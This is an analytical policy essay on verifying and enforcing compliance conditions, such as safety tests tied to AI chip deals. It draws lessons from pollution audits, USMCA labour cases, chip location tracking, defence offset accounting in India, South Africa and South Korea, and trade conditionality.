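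Changing who pays auditors can make their reports more accurate. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment with 473 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat, where plants normally hired their own pollution auditors. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other technicians repeat some of the measurements. In the second year, they also paid auditors for accuracy. Under the usual system, auditors reported many readings just below the legal limit when true pollution was higher. Auditors under the new system were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant complied, and the plants cut their pollution.

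Because the researchers made several changes together, the experiment cannot show how much the source of payment mattered by itself. But the full set of changes would be easy to copy. Chip buyers could pay for their audits through a fixed fee into a fund. Rather than letting buyers choose, the grantor could assign each buyer an auditor and send a different team to repeat a sample of the checks.

Auditors with no ties to developers would be harder to find than in Gujarat, because few people can assess an advanced model and many of them work for AI companies or may want to. By the time Ziosi and colleagues published their study of how to verify developers' claims, one of them had moved to Anthropic and one of the study's advisers had moved to OpenAI. The grantor could bar auditors from working for a company for a year or two after auditing it, but this would make recruitment even harder.

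An auditor paid by the grantor also needs a right of access. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI allowed METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models, to investigate. That was welcome, but an obligor free to refuse is most likely to do so when there is something to find. The agreement should therefore list the records and staff that an auditor may see and treat a refusal as a breach of contract. Payment by the grantor also does not remove every bias. A trade ministry that has just announced a large chip deal may not want to hear that the buyer is breaking it, so the auditor's findings should also go to an office that did not negotiate the deal.

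### Inspecting one factory after a complaint

Inspectors can see things that are missing from the records, but visiting every site regularly is expensive. The United States-Mexico-Canada Agreement (USMCA) concentrates the effort on places where someone has complained. Its Rapid Response Labor Mechanism deals with individual workplaces that deny workers the right to organise and bargain collectively, so the United States does not have to prove a general failure by Mexico to enforce its laws. The US case against Guatemala failed on that kind of claim.

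Congressional Research Service's *USMCA* (2026) and ICPA's *Labor* (2026), a tracker kept by an importers' association, together show how a case against a Mexican factory runs:

1. A union, a worker or anyone else with an interest petitions a US government committee about a named factory.
2. The committee looks for credible evidence. In three cases in autumn 2026 it took 30 to 33 days.
3. The United States asks Mexico to review the case. It can also suspend the final customs settlement on the factory's goods, which leaves importers unsure what they will owe.
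4. Mexico has 10 days to agree to the review, and 45 days from the request to complete it.
5. The two governments can agree on a plan to put things right. If they cannot settle the case, a panel of independent labour experts may examine it and visit the factory.
6. After an adverse finding, the United States can impose tariffs or penalties on the factory's goods, and can block imports in cases such as repeat offences.

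In August 2026 the Congressional Research Service counted about 40 American cases, while ICPA had found at least 50 by 13 October. ICPA also searches individual press releases, because some cases do not appear clearly on the US government's portal. Six cases went to a panel. Two panels found that the factory had denied workers' rights, and a third decided that it had no jurisdiction. ICPA could find no public outcome for the other three, for which the United States requested panels in December 2024.

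Most of the results came through settlements. By July 2025, US officials reported 26 resolved cases, nearly 45,000 workers helped and more than $6 million in back pay and benefits. That is only about $130 per worker, so most must have gained in other ways, such as being able to choose a different union. A case at a tyre factory in Jalisco shows how external pressure can matter. Two dismissed workers petitioned in October 2025, and in January 2026 Mexico concluded after a review that the company had not denied anyone's rights. In October the two governments nevertheless agreed on a plan that offers twelve dismissed workers either their jobs with full back pay or severance.

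The American Economic Liberties Project's *First Comprehensive Review of USMCA Labor Cases Shows Tool Delivered Wins* (2025) reports mixed results from the first 37 cases. Fired workers got their jobs back in nearly two-thirds of the concluded cases. But most cases since 2023 have not produced a new union or a new collective agreement. Promises of company neutrality and training in workers' rights did not always last, as a panel found in 2025 at Atento Servicios, a call-centre company. The group campaigns for stronger labour terms in trade deals, so its finding that the gains have shrunk may be more surprising than its praise.

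Outsiders also have trouble judging how the US government selects its cases. The group needed a freedom-of-information request to learn that there had been 56 petitions in five years, and the government does not publish its reasons for rejecting petitions. Spiegelman (2024), in *Analysts*, reports that two analysts, Inu Manak and Alfredo Carrillo Obregon, had already called early praise for the mechanism premature and asked for more transparency.

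Complaint-based inspection is also expensive. *The Rapid Response Labor Mechanism of the US–Mexico–Canada Agreement* (Bown and Claussen, 2024) stresses that both governments have devoted considerable money and staff to the mechanism. Congress provided $30 million over eight years for monitoring and for labour attachés in Mexico, and $180 million over four years to help Mexico carry out its labour reforms. The Trump administration has since cut funding for the responsible office.

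A chip exporter could use a similar procedure. Suppose an engineer alleges that a data centre abroad has trained a model above the threshold and that the developer released it without the institute's test. The exporter could pause shipments to that data centre while the host government investigated, without imposing the country-wide cut-off that Belfield proposes.

Complaints would probably be rarer in AI than in labour disputes. A worker who loses a job for joining a union knows it at once, whereas only a few employees may know that their company skipped a test, and they may have signed confidentiality agreements. The contract would have to protect people who come forward, and the grantor would still need some routine visits like those the International Labour Organization has made to Cambodian garment factories. A complaint may also come too late, because nobody can recall a model's weights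 once people have downloaded them, whereas a factory can still reinstate a worker after a year. Complaints are therefore more useful for deciding whether to send the next shipment than for stopping a dangerous release.

### Finding out where chips are

Technical measurement leaves the least room for interpretation, and governments have focused mostly on measuring where chips are. *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, examines location tracking as a remedy for large-scale smuggling.

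One way to check a chip's location is to have a trusted server send it a message, or "ping", and measure how long the reply takes. No signal can travel faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so the greatest possible distance is 300 kilometres times half the delay in milliseconds. If a chip replies to a server in Singapore within 4 milliseconds, it must be within 600 kilometres, so it could be in Kuala Lumpur but not in China. A slow reply is weaker evidence of location, because network traffic can also cause a delay. The method also requires proof that the reply came from the right chip, so each chip needs a protected digital identity.

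The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, would make location checks a condition of exporting advanced American chips. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) would allow pings, regular audits at the buyer's site, or regular certificates from an American company that keeps secure control of the chips. The Secretary of Commerce could approve other methods. An exporter might therefore comply through a technical measurement, an inspection or a company's own statement, and these differ greatly in independence.

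The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill by 42 votes to 0, according to the website Legis1. The committee's version, from March 2026, gives the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the requirement, instead of the original 180 days. A version drafted in June as an amendment to the annual defence bill (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) begins with a study of which mechanisms could reveal that someone had illegally diverted or accessed a chip.

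By early December 2026 the Act was not yet law, but it was one of three chip bills under consideration for the Senate's version of the defence bill. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reported that on 3 December Scott, the chair of the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for a group of bills restricting chip sales to China that committee members want in the final package. Congress usually passes the defence bill, so the Act has a fair chance of becoming law if the negotiators include it.

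In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsors the Act, recalled that Nvidia's representatives had reacted to the technical questions with "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) adds that the representatives put nothing in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. Foster wants the bill to pass, so his account is not neutral either. A grantor needs its own engineers to test such claims.

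Security is a more serious objection. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* warns that a location feature could give attackers a new way into the systems the chips run. The risk depends on the design. A chip that only replies to a timed signal is less exposed than one that accepts commands from abroad, and buyers would accept it more readily.

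Site audits have a different weakness. Rehman (2026) points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the committee's text requires "periodic" audits, which need not be random or at short notice. Rehman is a blogger without legal training, but the point is sound, because an operator that knows the date of a visit can prepare for it. Random visits to a sample of sites would deter more cheating than a fixed annual visit to each one, and could cost less.

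### What location leaves out

A signal locating 10,000 chips in Malaysia would help to show that the operator had kept a security condition. It would not show which customer abroad was renting the chips, what model that customer was training, or whether anyone had tested the model. Even a perfectly enforced Chip Security Act would therefore provide almost no evidence of whether a safety condition had been met.

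A site visit reveals somewhat more. Inspectors can compare serial numbers with the export licences, test the locks and access controls that protect model weights, and ask for customer records and logs of large training jobs. They could use the logs to estimate whether a run had crossed the threshold in the testing clause. But the developer may have run its tests in another building or country, and an inspector who finds a completed test report still has to decide whether the tests were any good.

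The grantor needs people who can test the model themselves, so the redrafted clause requires a public institute to do the testing and report directly to the grantor. The institute could also record a digital fingerprint of the model's weights, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. An inspector could later compute the code for the version in use and check that it matches the one recorded. Even a harmless update would change the code, so the parties would need a rule on which changes require a new test.

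No comparable instrument measures how thorough a test was. Two competent teams can examine the same model and disagree about whether it is dangerous because one thought of a question the other missed. Having a second institute repeat a sample of the tests, as the technicians in Gujarat repeated pollution readings, would expose careless work but would not catch a danger that neither team knew how to look for.

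## Counting compliance without inflated claims

Once a grantor has evidence of what an obligor did, it must decide how much of that work counts towards the obligation. A claim can exceed the real result because a multiplier turns modest spending into a large credit, because the obligor would have done the work anyway, or because the claim is false or breaks the agreement's rules.

Suppose an arms seller owes $100 million in offsets, and the buying government applies a multiplier of five to technology projects. The seller can meet the whole obligation by spending $20 million on such projects. If it had already planned half of that spending, only $10 million is additional. An auditor might then find that $4 million of the new money went on equipment that the rules exclude, which would leave $6 million of new, eligible spending.

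| What someone could report | Amount |
| --- | --- |
| Credit towards the obligation | $100 million |
| Actual spending | $20 million |
| Additional spending | $10 million |
| Additional spending that meets the rules | $6 million |

The multiplier also magnifies errors. If the multiplier is five and the buyer rejects $4 million of spending, the buyer should cancel $20 million of credit and add that amount back to what the seller owes.

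A buyer can correct for a multiplier exactly, because it chose the number. It can find many ineligible claims by comparing invoices with the rules. Additionality is harder to measure, because no invoice records what the seller would have done without the agreement, so any answer is an estimate.

### Multipliers in the American data

In practice, multipliers seem to account for much less of the value in offset totals than the example may suggest, which is most of it. The transactions that US firms reported to the Bureau of Industry and Security for 1993 to 2015 had an actual value of $75.6 billion and a credit value of $88.8 billion, about 17.5 per cent higher. Buyers applied a multiplier above one to 1,759 of the 14,700 transactions, or 12 per cent. In 2015 they did so for 43 of 651, or 6.6 per cent, and credit exceeded actual value by about 5 per cent.

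| Type of activity, 1993–2015 | Share of transactions with a multiplier above one | Credit in excess of actual value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Investment | 31% | 70% |
| Training | 34% | 65% |
| Technology transfer | 22% | 20% |
| Subcontracting | 9% | 13% |
| Purchases | 7% | 6% |

Buyers used multipliers most often for training and investment, which make up a small part of the total, so the average is low even though some credits were very generous. In 1999 firms received $23 million of credit for two licensed-production transactions worth $460,000, a multiplier of fifty. In 2011, 21 training transactions worth $89 million earned $483 million of credit. Over the whole period, the extra credit comes to about $7.5 million for each transaction with a multiplier above one. If those transactions were of average size, around $5 million, a typical multiplier of about 2.5 would account for that extra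 credit.

The gap between credit and actual value captures only one kind of inflation. Firms report the actual value themselves, and much of what they provide has no market price. If a firm values a $1 million training course at $5 million, the extra $4 million counts as actual value and does not widen the gap. Multipliers below one, which buyers use to discourage some activities, also hide part of the effect of multipliers above one. In 2006, for example, technology transfers worth $718 million earned only $638 million of credit.

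The figures also don't include any estimate of additionality, which is especially doubtful for purchases, the largest category. The American data are good evidence that multipliers are not the main reason to distrust offset totals, at least for US exporters up to 2015, but they provide very little evidence about the other two problems.

### What India's auditors found

India's records are more useful for studying ineligible claims, because its national auditor has compared what foreign suppliers owed with what they claimed and what the defence ministry accepted. India introduced offsets in 2005 and normally asked suppliers to return 30 per cent of a large contract's value to Indian industry through purchases, investment or technology. The auditor's figures are in crore, an Indian unit of ten million.

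The Comptroller and Auditor General of India's *Management of Defence Offsets* (2012) examined all 16 offset contracts signed since 2005, worth Rs 18,445 crore. In five of them, suppliers were to provide ready-made equipment and services worth Rs 3,410 crore, or about $725 million, to which Indian partners would add nothing. The auditor held that only value added in India should count. Boeing had offered a wind tunnel for India's defence research organisation, DRDO, with its sale of C-17 transport aircraft, and safety seminars with its sale of P-8I patrol aircraft. Several suppliers had offered training simulators.

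The ministry replied that its acquisition council had approved the wind tunnel, and that it had not yet given any credit for the C-17 simulators. The auditor pointed out that the council had ruled at the same meeting that this kind of investment was not allowed. Because officials had not settled what counted before they signed, a supplier could deliver something India needed, as the wind tunnel may well have been, and still not have met its obligation. Rejecting the claim would not solve the problem, because the supplier would then have to find another project to make up the shortfall.

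Some of the Indian partners were also ineligible. Foreign owners could hold no more than 26 per cent of a partner company, but they held 96 per cent of Wärtsilä India and all of Thales International India. The Thales company was a partner in a sale of Thales radars, so the supplier could have earned credit by doing business with its own group. The suppliers agreed to remove both companies after the auditor objected.

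The cell that the ministry set up to monitor offsets relied mainly on suppliers' own figures and could not verify them independently. At one stage the cell told the ministry that it was unclear what help it was supposed to give.

A later audit, which reached parliament in September 2020, followed the money from obligation to acceptance. ThePrint's *CAG report flags vendors' 'dilly-dallying' on offsets deals, cites Rafale as example* gives the totals for 46 contracts:

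| Position in December 2018 | Rs crore | Share of what was due |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Due from suppliers | 19,223 | 100% |
| Claimed by suppliers | 11,396 | 59% |
| Accepted by the ministry | 5,457 | 28% |

A minister who reported the claims as results would have given a figure roughly twice what the ministry had accepted. Even the accepted amount may include purchases that suppliers would have made anyway, because the auditor checked claims only against the rules.

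The auditor also examined in detail a sample of claims from 17 contracts, worth Rs 2,711 crore. The ministry had passed only Rs 410 crore of these, or 15 per cent, according to The Pioneer's *Accuses Dassault, MBDA of violating obligations*. That rate probably does not represent the whole programme. If the sampled claims are part of the Rs 11,396 crore total, the ministry accepted about 58 per cent of the rest, and auditors often look hardest where they expect trouble.

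According to the auditor, the ministry rejected most of the other claims because they did not comply with the contract or the procurement rules. But slow checking also seems to explain some of the shortfall. *Defence Offsets* (Raghu, 2020), an article in a political party's weekly, cites the audit's finding that Boeing had claimed 90 per cent of its P-8I offsets while officials had verified only 6 per cent. An unchecked claim may still be valid, so a useful tally would count unchecked and rejected claims separately.

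India used multipliers to encourage suppliers to share technology, with little success. From 2013 a supplier could earn triple credit for providing advanced technology to DRDO. But Raghu reports that in the contracts signed up to 2018, purchases made up 90 per cent of planned offsets by value and no supplier had transferred technology or invested in research. A supplier that can meet its obligation by buying parts has little reason to give up technology that protects its business, even for triple credit.

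The top multiplier has since risen to four. In July 2026, parliament's Public Accounts Committee recommended abolishing all multipliers except a factor of two for key areas and technologies, according to PRS Legislative Research's *Standing Committee Report Summary* (2026).

### Why India's later figures disagree

More recent figures cannot be compared with the 28 per cent accepted in 2018, though they look much better, because they do not separate accepted claims from rejected ones. The ministry told a committee of the Parliament of India that suppliers had claimed $9.21 billion of the $10.02 billion due by 7 January 2026, or 92 per cent, and that claims worth $7.24 billion had been "disposed". That word is easy to mistake for "accepted", but The Wire's *PAC's Retrospective Examination of Defence Offsets Seems Odd* (2026), by the ministry's former acquisitions adviser Amit Cowshish, describes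 these claims as audited and "either accepted or rejected".

Cowshish argues that the backlog of undecided claims reflects slow administration, not widespread failure by suppliers. *India's Defence Offset Policy Seems to Have Run Its Course*, an earlier article by Cowshish in The Wire, reports that claims worth $1.82 billion were awaiting a decision in December 2024. By January 2026 the backlog had grown to $1.97 billion. But officials can reject the claims they process, so quick processing would not prove that the claims were sound.

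The Public Accounts Committee found that about 45 per cent of obligations remained unfulfilled in December 2025, even though suppliers had claimed to have fulfilled more than 90 per cent. The two figures probably have different denominators. India has signed offset contracts worth $13.2 billion in all, some of which run until 2033, and $7.24 billion is 55 per cent of that. The committee may therefore have counted obligations that were not yet due as unfulfilled.

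South Asian Herald's *India Plans Technology-Driven Defense Offset Overhaul* reports that suppliers had claimed $9.45 billion by December 2025, which is more than the ministry's figure for January. A running total should fall only if suppliers withdrew claims or someone changed the counting method. An official announcing progress could truthfully cite any of these numbers.

The ministry also presents 371 Indian offset partners as a result of the policy, but many of these companies may have existed before it. To know what the policy contributed, the ministry would need to know how much business they gained because of it.

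### How many jobs South Africa gained

In 1999 South Africa agreed to buy fighter jets, helicopters, warships and submarines for about R30 billion before finance costs. The sellers' offset promises helped to win over members of parliament, according to Corruption Watch's *Arms deal offsets*. Alfreds, in *Belief in offsets was naive*, reports that the sellers promised 64,165 jobs and between R104 billion and R110 billion in investment, but that the result was 13,690 jobs and R6 billion. That would be 21 per cent of the jobs and less than 6 per cent of the investment, although the investment figures may not be comparable, because offset totals often include export sales.

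People who have studied or defended the deal give very different numbers of jobs:

| Jobs | Where the number comes from | What it covers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| About 65,000 | The original promise | Direct and indirect jobs, including construction |
| 26,000 | The trade department's review, as quoted by a critic in parliament | Ten years of the industrial programme |
| 13,690 | Alfreds | The arms deal |
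| More than 11,916 | An official commission of inquiry | Jobs "created or retained" |
| 6,371 | The trade department | The programme of BAE Systems and Saab |

The website of the People's Assembly, which follows South Africa's parliament, has the critic's speech and a transcript of a reply from a defender of the deal. The defender said the target was cumulative and included the people who built a factory as well as those who later worked in it. By that method, the defender said, the sellers had met the target.

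The counting method can greatly change the job total. If 500 people spend a year building a plant that then employs 200, a cumulative count gives 700 jobs, although no more than 500 people worked there at once and only 200 jobs lasted. This is honest if everyone knows the definition, but voters who heard about 65,000 jobs probably imagined more permanent work.

According to SAnews' *Arms procurement report released*, the inquiry led by Judge Willie Seriti concluded that the deal had created the projected number of jobs and that the offsets had substantially materialised. The inquiry's own count of "higher than" 11,916 jobs does not obviously support that conclusion, given that about 65,000 were promised. A South African court set aside the inquiry's findings in 2019.

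The phrase "created or retained" is also a problem. A new job can be checked, at least partly, against payroll records, but counting a job as retained depends entirely on a judgement that the worker would otherwise have lost it. Van Dyk, Haines and Wood, in *Development in Adversity*, credit the defence part of the offset programme with retaining some 58,000 jobs. They may be right that the programme slowed the decline of the country's arms industry. But they also argue that it tripled gross national product, which is hard to believe of any offset programme and makes their jobs estimate less convincing.

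Checking the records did not resolve the dispute. The trade department's own audit could not verify the number of jobs, according to Bizcommunity's *Tough questions remain over arms deal jobs*. The newspaper City Press, in a report on Fin24, found overstated job numbers, loans presented as investments and supposedly successful projects that had disappeared. A loan might help a business, but the business has to pay it back, so counting it as an investment exaggerates what the seller gave.

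The safest conclusion is that South Africa gained some jobs, probably far fewer than the public expected, and that no published total is reliable. More auditing afterwards could not have made the totals fully reliable, because once the work was under way, nobody could go back and record how many people each company had employed, or planned to employ, before the deal.

### Relabelled safety work

AI developers could exaggerate their compliance in similar ways. The simplest is to relabel existing work. Suppose a developer spent $20 million on safety research two years ago and $30 million last year, and promises a grantor $50 million for the coming year. That is $20 million more than last year, but only about $10 million of it is additional, because spending was growing by $10 million a year and would probably have reached $40 million anyway.

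The label "safety research" can cover both stopping a chatbot from insulting customers and studying whether a model would resist being switched off. A developer can also move staff to a safety budget heading without changing what they do. The grantor therefore needs a list of the projects that count as well as a total.

Measuring additionality can seem unfair to careful developers. A company that has tested every model for years gets no credit for continuing, while a negligent rival gets full credit for starting. If the difference is large enough, a developer that expects a deal might delay its safety work until the grantor will pay for it. The grantor should therefore base the decision to let a developer keep its benefit on whether it has met the required standard, regardless of who met it first. It should use additionality separately, to decide how much extra to offer for signing.

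### Favourable tests

A carefully chosen test is the closest equivalent to a generous multiplier, because a little evidence earns full credit. If a model has an even chance of staying below the danger limit in any one round of testing, a developer that runs four rounds and submits only the best will have a passing result 94 per cent of the time.

Developers can already choose which results to disclose when they compete on capability. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) found that Meta privately tested 27 versions of its models on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking, before releasing Llama 4. A company that can withhold its weaker results will tend to look better than it is. Doing the same in safety testing would be more serious, because the hidden results would be the ones that revealed a danger.

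Having a public institute run the tests removes much but not all of this freedom. The developer could still give the testers too little time, or withhold the software tools that make the model more capable in ordinary use. A passing result should count only for the version whose fingerprint the institute recorded, used with the tools the institute had.

### Scores based on published evidence

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored 16 AI companies that had signed eight commitments from 2023 onwards. The commitments included testing models before release, protecting model weights and reporting on what models can do. The researchers wrote a detailed rubric for each commitment and awarded points for what each company had publicly disclosed.

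OpenAI had the highest score, 83 per cent, while the average was 53 per cent. The average for protecting model weights was 17 per cent, with 11 of the 16 companies scoring zero.

A zero means that the researchers found no public evidence that met the rubric. A company with a zero might still protect its model weights well but prefer not to describe how. Conversely, a company can earn points for a well-written policy that its staff ignore. The scores are therefore good evidence of how openly companies report on their promises, but weaker evidence of whether they keep them.

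The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, collected evidence on 33 indicators for seven companies and asked a panel of experts to grade them for its *AI Safety Index* of July 2025. Anthropic received the best overall grade, a C+. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind reported substantial testing for abilities that could lead to large-scale harm. The index measures companies against what the experts consider good practice, so a company could keep all its promises and still get a poor grade.

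Both studies appeared before California passed its law on safety frameworks. Companies now have to publish more, so their scores may rise even if their safety practices don't change. Neither study estimates additionality, so a company that had a testing team long before it signed the White House commitments could earn the same points as one that hired a team to fulfil them.

A policy should earn credit under a contract only when there is evidence that someone has used it. If a framework says the developer will delay a release after a bad result, an auditor could ask for the results of the last three models and the minutes of the meetings that approved their release. One case in which managers postponed a release after reading a worrying result would be stronger evidence than a longer document. If no model has come near the limit that would trigger a delay, the auditor could at least confirm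 that managers saw the results before deciding whether to release.

### A tally for the testing clause

Suppose that in one year a developer trains five models covered by the redrafted testing clause and reports that all five passed. An auditor finds that staff used one model before the institute received it, and that the developer altered another after its test. The grantor accepts the other three tests. The developer already had to run two of those under an agreement with another government.

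| Measure | Tests | Share of the five due |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claimed | 5 | 100% |
| Accepted | 3 | 60% |
| Accepted and additional | 1 | 20% |

These numbers measure different things. The developer broke the clause twice, and the three good tests do not make up for that. The two compulsory tests still satisfy the clause, so the grantor cannot treat them as breaches. But if the grantor had known about the other agreement before signing, it could have offered fewer chips or asked for more.

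The tally also leaves out how dangerous each model was, so the grantor should name the models that failed as well as counting them.

### Rules for counting

Most of these problems are cheaper to prevent in the contract than to investigate later. A grantor could adopt the following rules:

1. **Fix the baseline before signature.** An annex should list the safety work that the obligor already does, has budgeted for or owes under laws and other agreements. The evidence should date from before the negotiations began, so that the obligor cannot postpone work in order to claim it later. For spending, the baseline should follow the recent trend instead of repeating last year's figure.
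2. **Settle what is eligible in advance.** The contract should name the evidence required for each item and the official who decides doubtful cases. The obligor should be able to get a binding answer before it spends the money, which would have avoided the argument over India's wind tunnel.
3. **Keep multipliers away from safety terms.** They have no place in a pass-or-fail term. If a grantor uses them for investment or training, it should publish the actual value beside the credit.
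4. **Register tests before running them.** The developer and the institute should record the model version, the tools and the planned number of rounds. They should then report every result, including those from abandoned rounds.
5. **Define each unit.** A contract that promises jobs, for instance, should distinguish temporary from permanent ones and new from retained ones. A contract that promises tests should state what makes a test complete.
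6. **Report each stage separately.** The grantor should publish what was due, claimed, awaiting a decision, accepted and rejected, all for the same date. Obligations that fall due in later years belong in a separate line.
7. **Set a deadline for decisions.** An undecided claim should not count as accepted, but the grantor should have to decide within a fixed period, such as 60 days. Otherwise an honest obligor may wait years for credit, and a dishonest one may collect several tranches before anyone reads its paperwork.

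## Penalties and renegotiation

If a grantor finds that an obligor has skipped a required test, the contract probably provides for a penalty. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, 36 of the 38 offset agreements that American arms firms reported signing in 2015 included a penalty for failing to deliver. Some penalties were damages fixed in advance or fees on the unfilled part of the obligation. Others increased the obligation or relied on a bank guarantee.

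The bureau's published figures do not show how often buyers collect penalties. Goodman compared 14 countries that buy American arms and found that a fine of 5 to 10 per cent of the outstanding obligation is common on paper. India regularly imposes penalties, while Malaysia and Taiwan prefer to settle. Britain does not appear to fine anyone, but refuses to work again with a company that fails to deliver. Goodman had too little information to rate enforcement in five of the 14 countries.

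Even a fine that the buyer always collects can be too small to make the seller meet its obligation. Suppose a seller still owes $100 million of offset work, which would cost it $30 million to carry out, and the contract sets a fine of 10 per cent of the amount owed. If paying the $10 million fine ends the obligation, the seller saves $20 million by paying it instead of doing the work. If the seller expects the buyer to collect only one time in four, the expected cost of not doing the work falls to $2.5 million.

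Buyers have several reasons not to collect penalties. They usually still need what they are buying, and a dispute could delay it. Withdrawing the benefit can also cost the grantor's own companies sales. The officials who negotiated the deal may not want to admit that they chose the wrong partner or wrote bad terms, and a waiver lets them avoid doing so, often with few visible drawbacks.

### South Korea's satellite

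All of these pressures could have affected South Korea's purchase of 40 F-35 fighters, agreed in September 2014. The US government sold the jets, which Lockheed Martin makes, and Lockheed owed the offset. Yang gives the value of its main promises:

| Promise | Value | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A military communications satellite | $2.1 billion | Launched in July 2020, about two years late |
| Technology for South Korea's own KF-X fighter | $1.4 billion | The US government blocked four of 25 technologies |
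| Purchases from small Korean firms | $300 million | 23.4 per cent fulfilled when Yang reported |

The satellite depended on an elaborate financing plan, which the broker Blenheim Capital Holdings describes in its *Petition for Writ of Certiorari* (2023), a request to the US Supreme Court. Lockheed would pay Blenheim $150 million, and Blenheim would borrow more and buy three satellites from Airbus. One would go to South Korea, and the other two would earn enough commercially to repay the loans. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States as Amicus Curiae* (2024) adds that the $150 million would come from South Korea, as part of its payment for the jets. The satellite was therefore never entirely free, and it depended on the success of a private business.

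In September 2015 Lockheed told South Korea's arms procurement agency, DAPA, that the project would cost far more than expected, according to Tech Wire Asia's *Lockheed Martin cost South Korea $25m in defense spending after long delay* (2016). Work stopped, and Lockheed asked South Korea to cover the excess. Talks resumed a year later with the US government's help. Officially, the United States is not a party to offset agreements. Goodman reports that Korean officials were frustrated when their American counterparts would not detail the offset costs included in the jets' price.

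Yang reported in *Delay in Launch of Korea's First Dedicated Military Communication Satellite* that a committee chaired by the defence minister approved an agreement to resume the project. DAPA estimated that Lockheed owed about $25 million for an 18-month delay but decided not to claim it, citing the national interest and the urgent need for the satellite. At about 1.2 per cent of the satellite's stated value, the sum was probably too small to make Lockheed hurry or to justify South Korea risking another long dispute.

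South Korea may have given up much more than the penalty. Yang reports in *Will Lockheed Martin's F-35, Which Betrayed Us, Be Purchased Additionaly?* that the revised agreement used a later cut in the price of the jets to pay for the satellite, and quotes a government official who called the waiver a clear violation of the rules. Blenheim Capital Holdings alleges that South Korea also added $155 million in cash and promised Lockheed $500 million in extra offset credits, which would mean that it rewarded Lockheed for belatedly meeting an existing obligation.

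These claims need some caution because Yang counts five satellites where the American court papers describe one for South Korea, and because Blenheim was suing for $500 million, alleging that the others had cut it out of the deal. The American courts never decided whether Blenheim was right. They held that the purchase was an act of state and that South Korea was immune, and in June 2024 the Supreme Court refused to hear an appeal, according to Asia Economy's *Government Wins Defense Lawsuit Worth 690 Billion KRW Over F-35 Fighter Jets*.

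The other promises also went badly. *State auditor looking into KF-X project* (Lee, 2017) describes the loss of the four technologies as a severe crisis for the Korean fighter. Lockheed could not have transferred them without its government's permission, so a larger fine would not have helped. Korean officials had also recommended 246 products from 73 small firms, but Lockheed bought only 30, from 12 firms. An official at another foreign arms company told Yang that small Korean suppliers often lacked the expertise to compete, so an unrealistic target may explain some of the shortfall.

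South Korea's state auditor found in 2019 that DAPA had not followed the offset rules in the negotiations. Grevatt reported in *South Korea's F-35 offset programme under fire* that the auditor kept the details confidential. According to Goodman, the audit found that officials had given the defence minister false information that favoured Lockheed, and the officials received small financial penalties. South Korea later approved buying about 20 more F-35s. The British approach of refusing future business would have been hard to apply, because a country that already flies one fighter has strong reasons to buy more of the same type.

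### Why private bargaining invites corruption

Offset projects are an unusually convenient way to pay a bribe. The seller has to spend money in the buyer's country anyway, and officials can often choose which local company receives it. If one of them secretly owns that company, the bribe also counts towards the seller's offset obligation. Goodman quotes a lawyer for arms firms who described a client that agreed to help finance a hotel in an African country. The spouse of the country's leader owned the company building the hotel, and each dollar from the client would earn five dollars of offset credit.

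Secrecy makes corruption harder to detect, because outsiders cannot compare a project's price with its value. The power to waive penalties creates another opportunity for it, since a seller facing a $50 million fine might pay an official $1 million to waive the fine.

Two former executives of Ferrostaal, an industrial services company, pleaded guilty to paying €62 million in bribes to officials in Greece and Portugal over German submarine sales to those countries. According to Tufts University's *International arms trade*, they received fines and suspended prison sentences in December 2011, and the company agreed to pay €140 million.

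The convictions concerned the sales themselves. According to Corruption Tracker, prosecutors in Portugal also suspected fraud in the offset, which was due by 2012 but only 25 per cent complete by 2010. The suspected cost to taxpayers was up to €34 million, but a Lisbon court acquitted the defendants in 2014. The case is good evidence that a company bribed officials to win an arms deal with an offset attached, but it does not prove that anyone used the offset to bribe them.

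A developer required to run safety tests could likewise pay an official to excuse a missed test. Therefore, the people who negotiate the benefit should not have the power to waive the condition.

### When trade benefits depend on conduct

Governments have also threatened to withdraw trade benefits over human rights. In May 1993 President Clinton made China's access to normal American tariffs, known as most-favoured-nation status, depend on its human rights record. The president already had to renew this status every year. Clinton's Executive Order 12850 set firm requirements on emigration and prison labour, and asked for "overall, significant progress" on other matters, including political prisoners and the protection of Tibet's culture.

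China behaved as though its status was safe. It detained several dissidents around the time the US Secretary of State visited in March 1994. American companies and economic officials lobbied for renewal. On 26 May 1994 Clinton acknowledged that China had not made the required progress, but he renewed its status anyway and ended the link with human rights. He noted that exports to China supported more than 150,000 American jobs. The main sanction he announced was a ban on imports of Chinese guns and ammunition.

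Part of the problem was the size of the threat. Withdrawal would have raised tariffs on nearly all Chinese goods and invited retaliation against American exporters, so it was too costly a response to partial failures. A threat to ban goods from particular state-owned companies would have been less frightening but more credible.

The European Union did carry out its threat to withdraw extra tariff cuts from Sri Lanka. It had granted them under its GSP+ scheme on condition that the country implemented international agreements on human rights and other matters. After an investigation found serious failures during and after the civil war, the EU offered to delay withdrawal if Sri Lanka made specific commitments. The government refused, calling this interference, and the country lost the extra cuts in August 2010. Its clothing exports nevertheless grew strongly the following year.

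The EU restored the tariff cuts in 2017, two years after Sri Lankans had elected a new president who promised reform. Losing the cuts may have given the new government another reason to cooperate, but it had not changed the old government's policy. In 2021 the European Parliament was still asking Sri Lanka to repeal its harsh anti-terrorism law.

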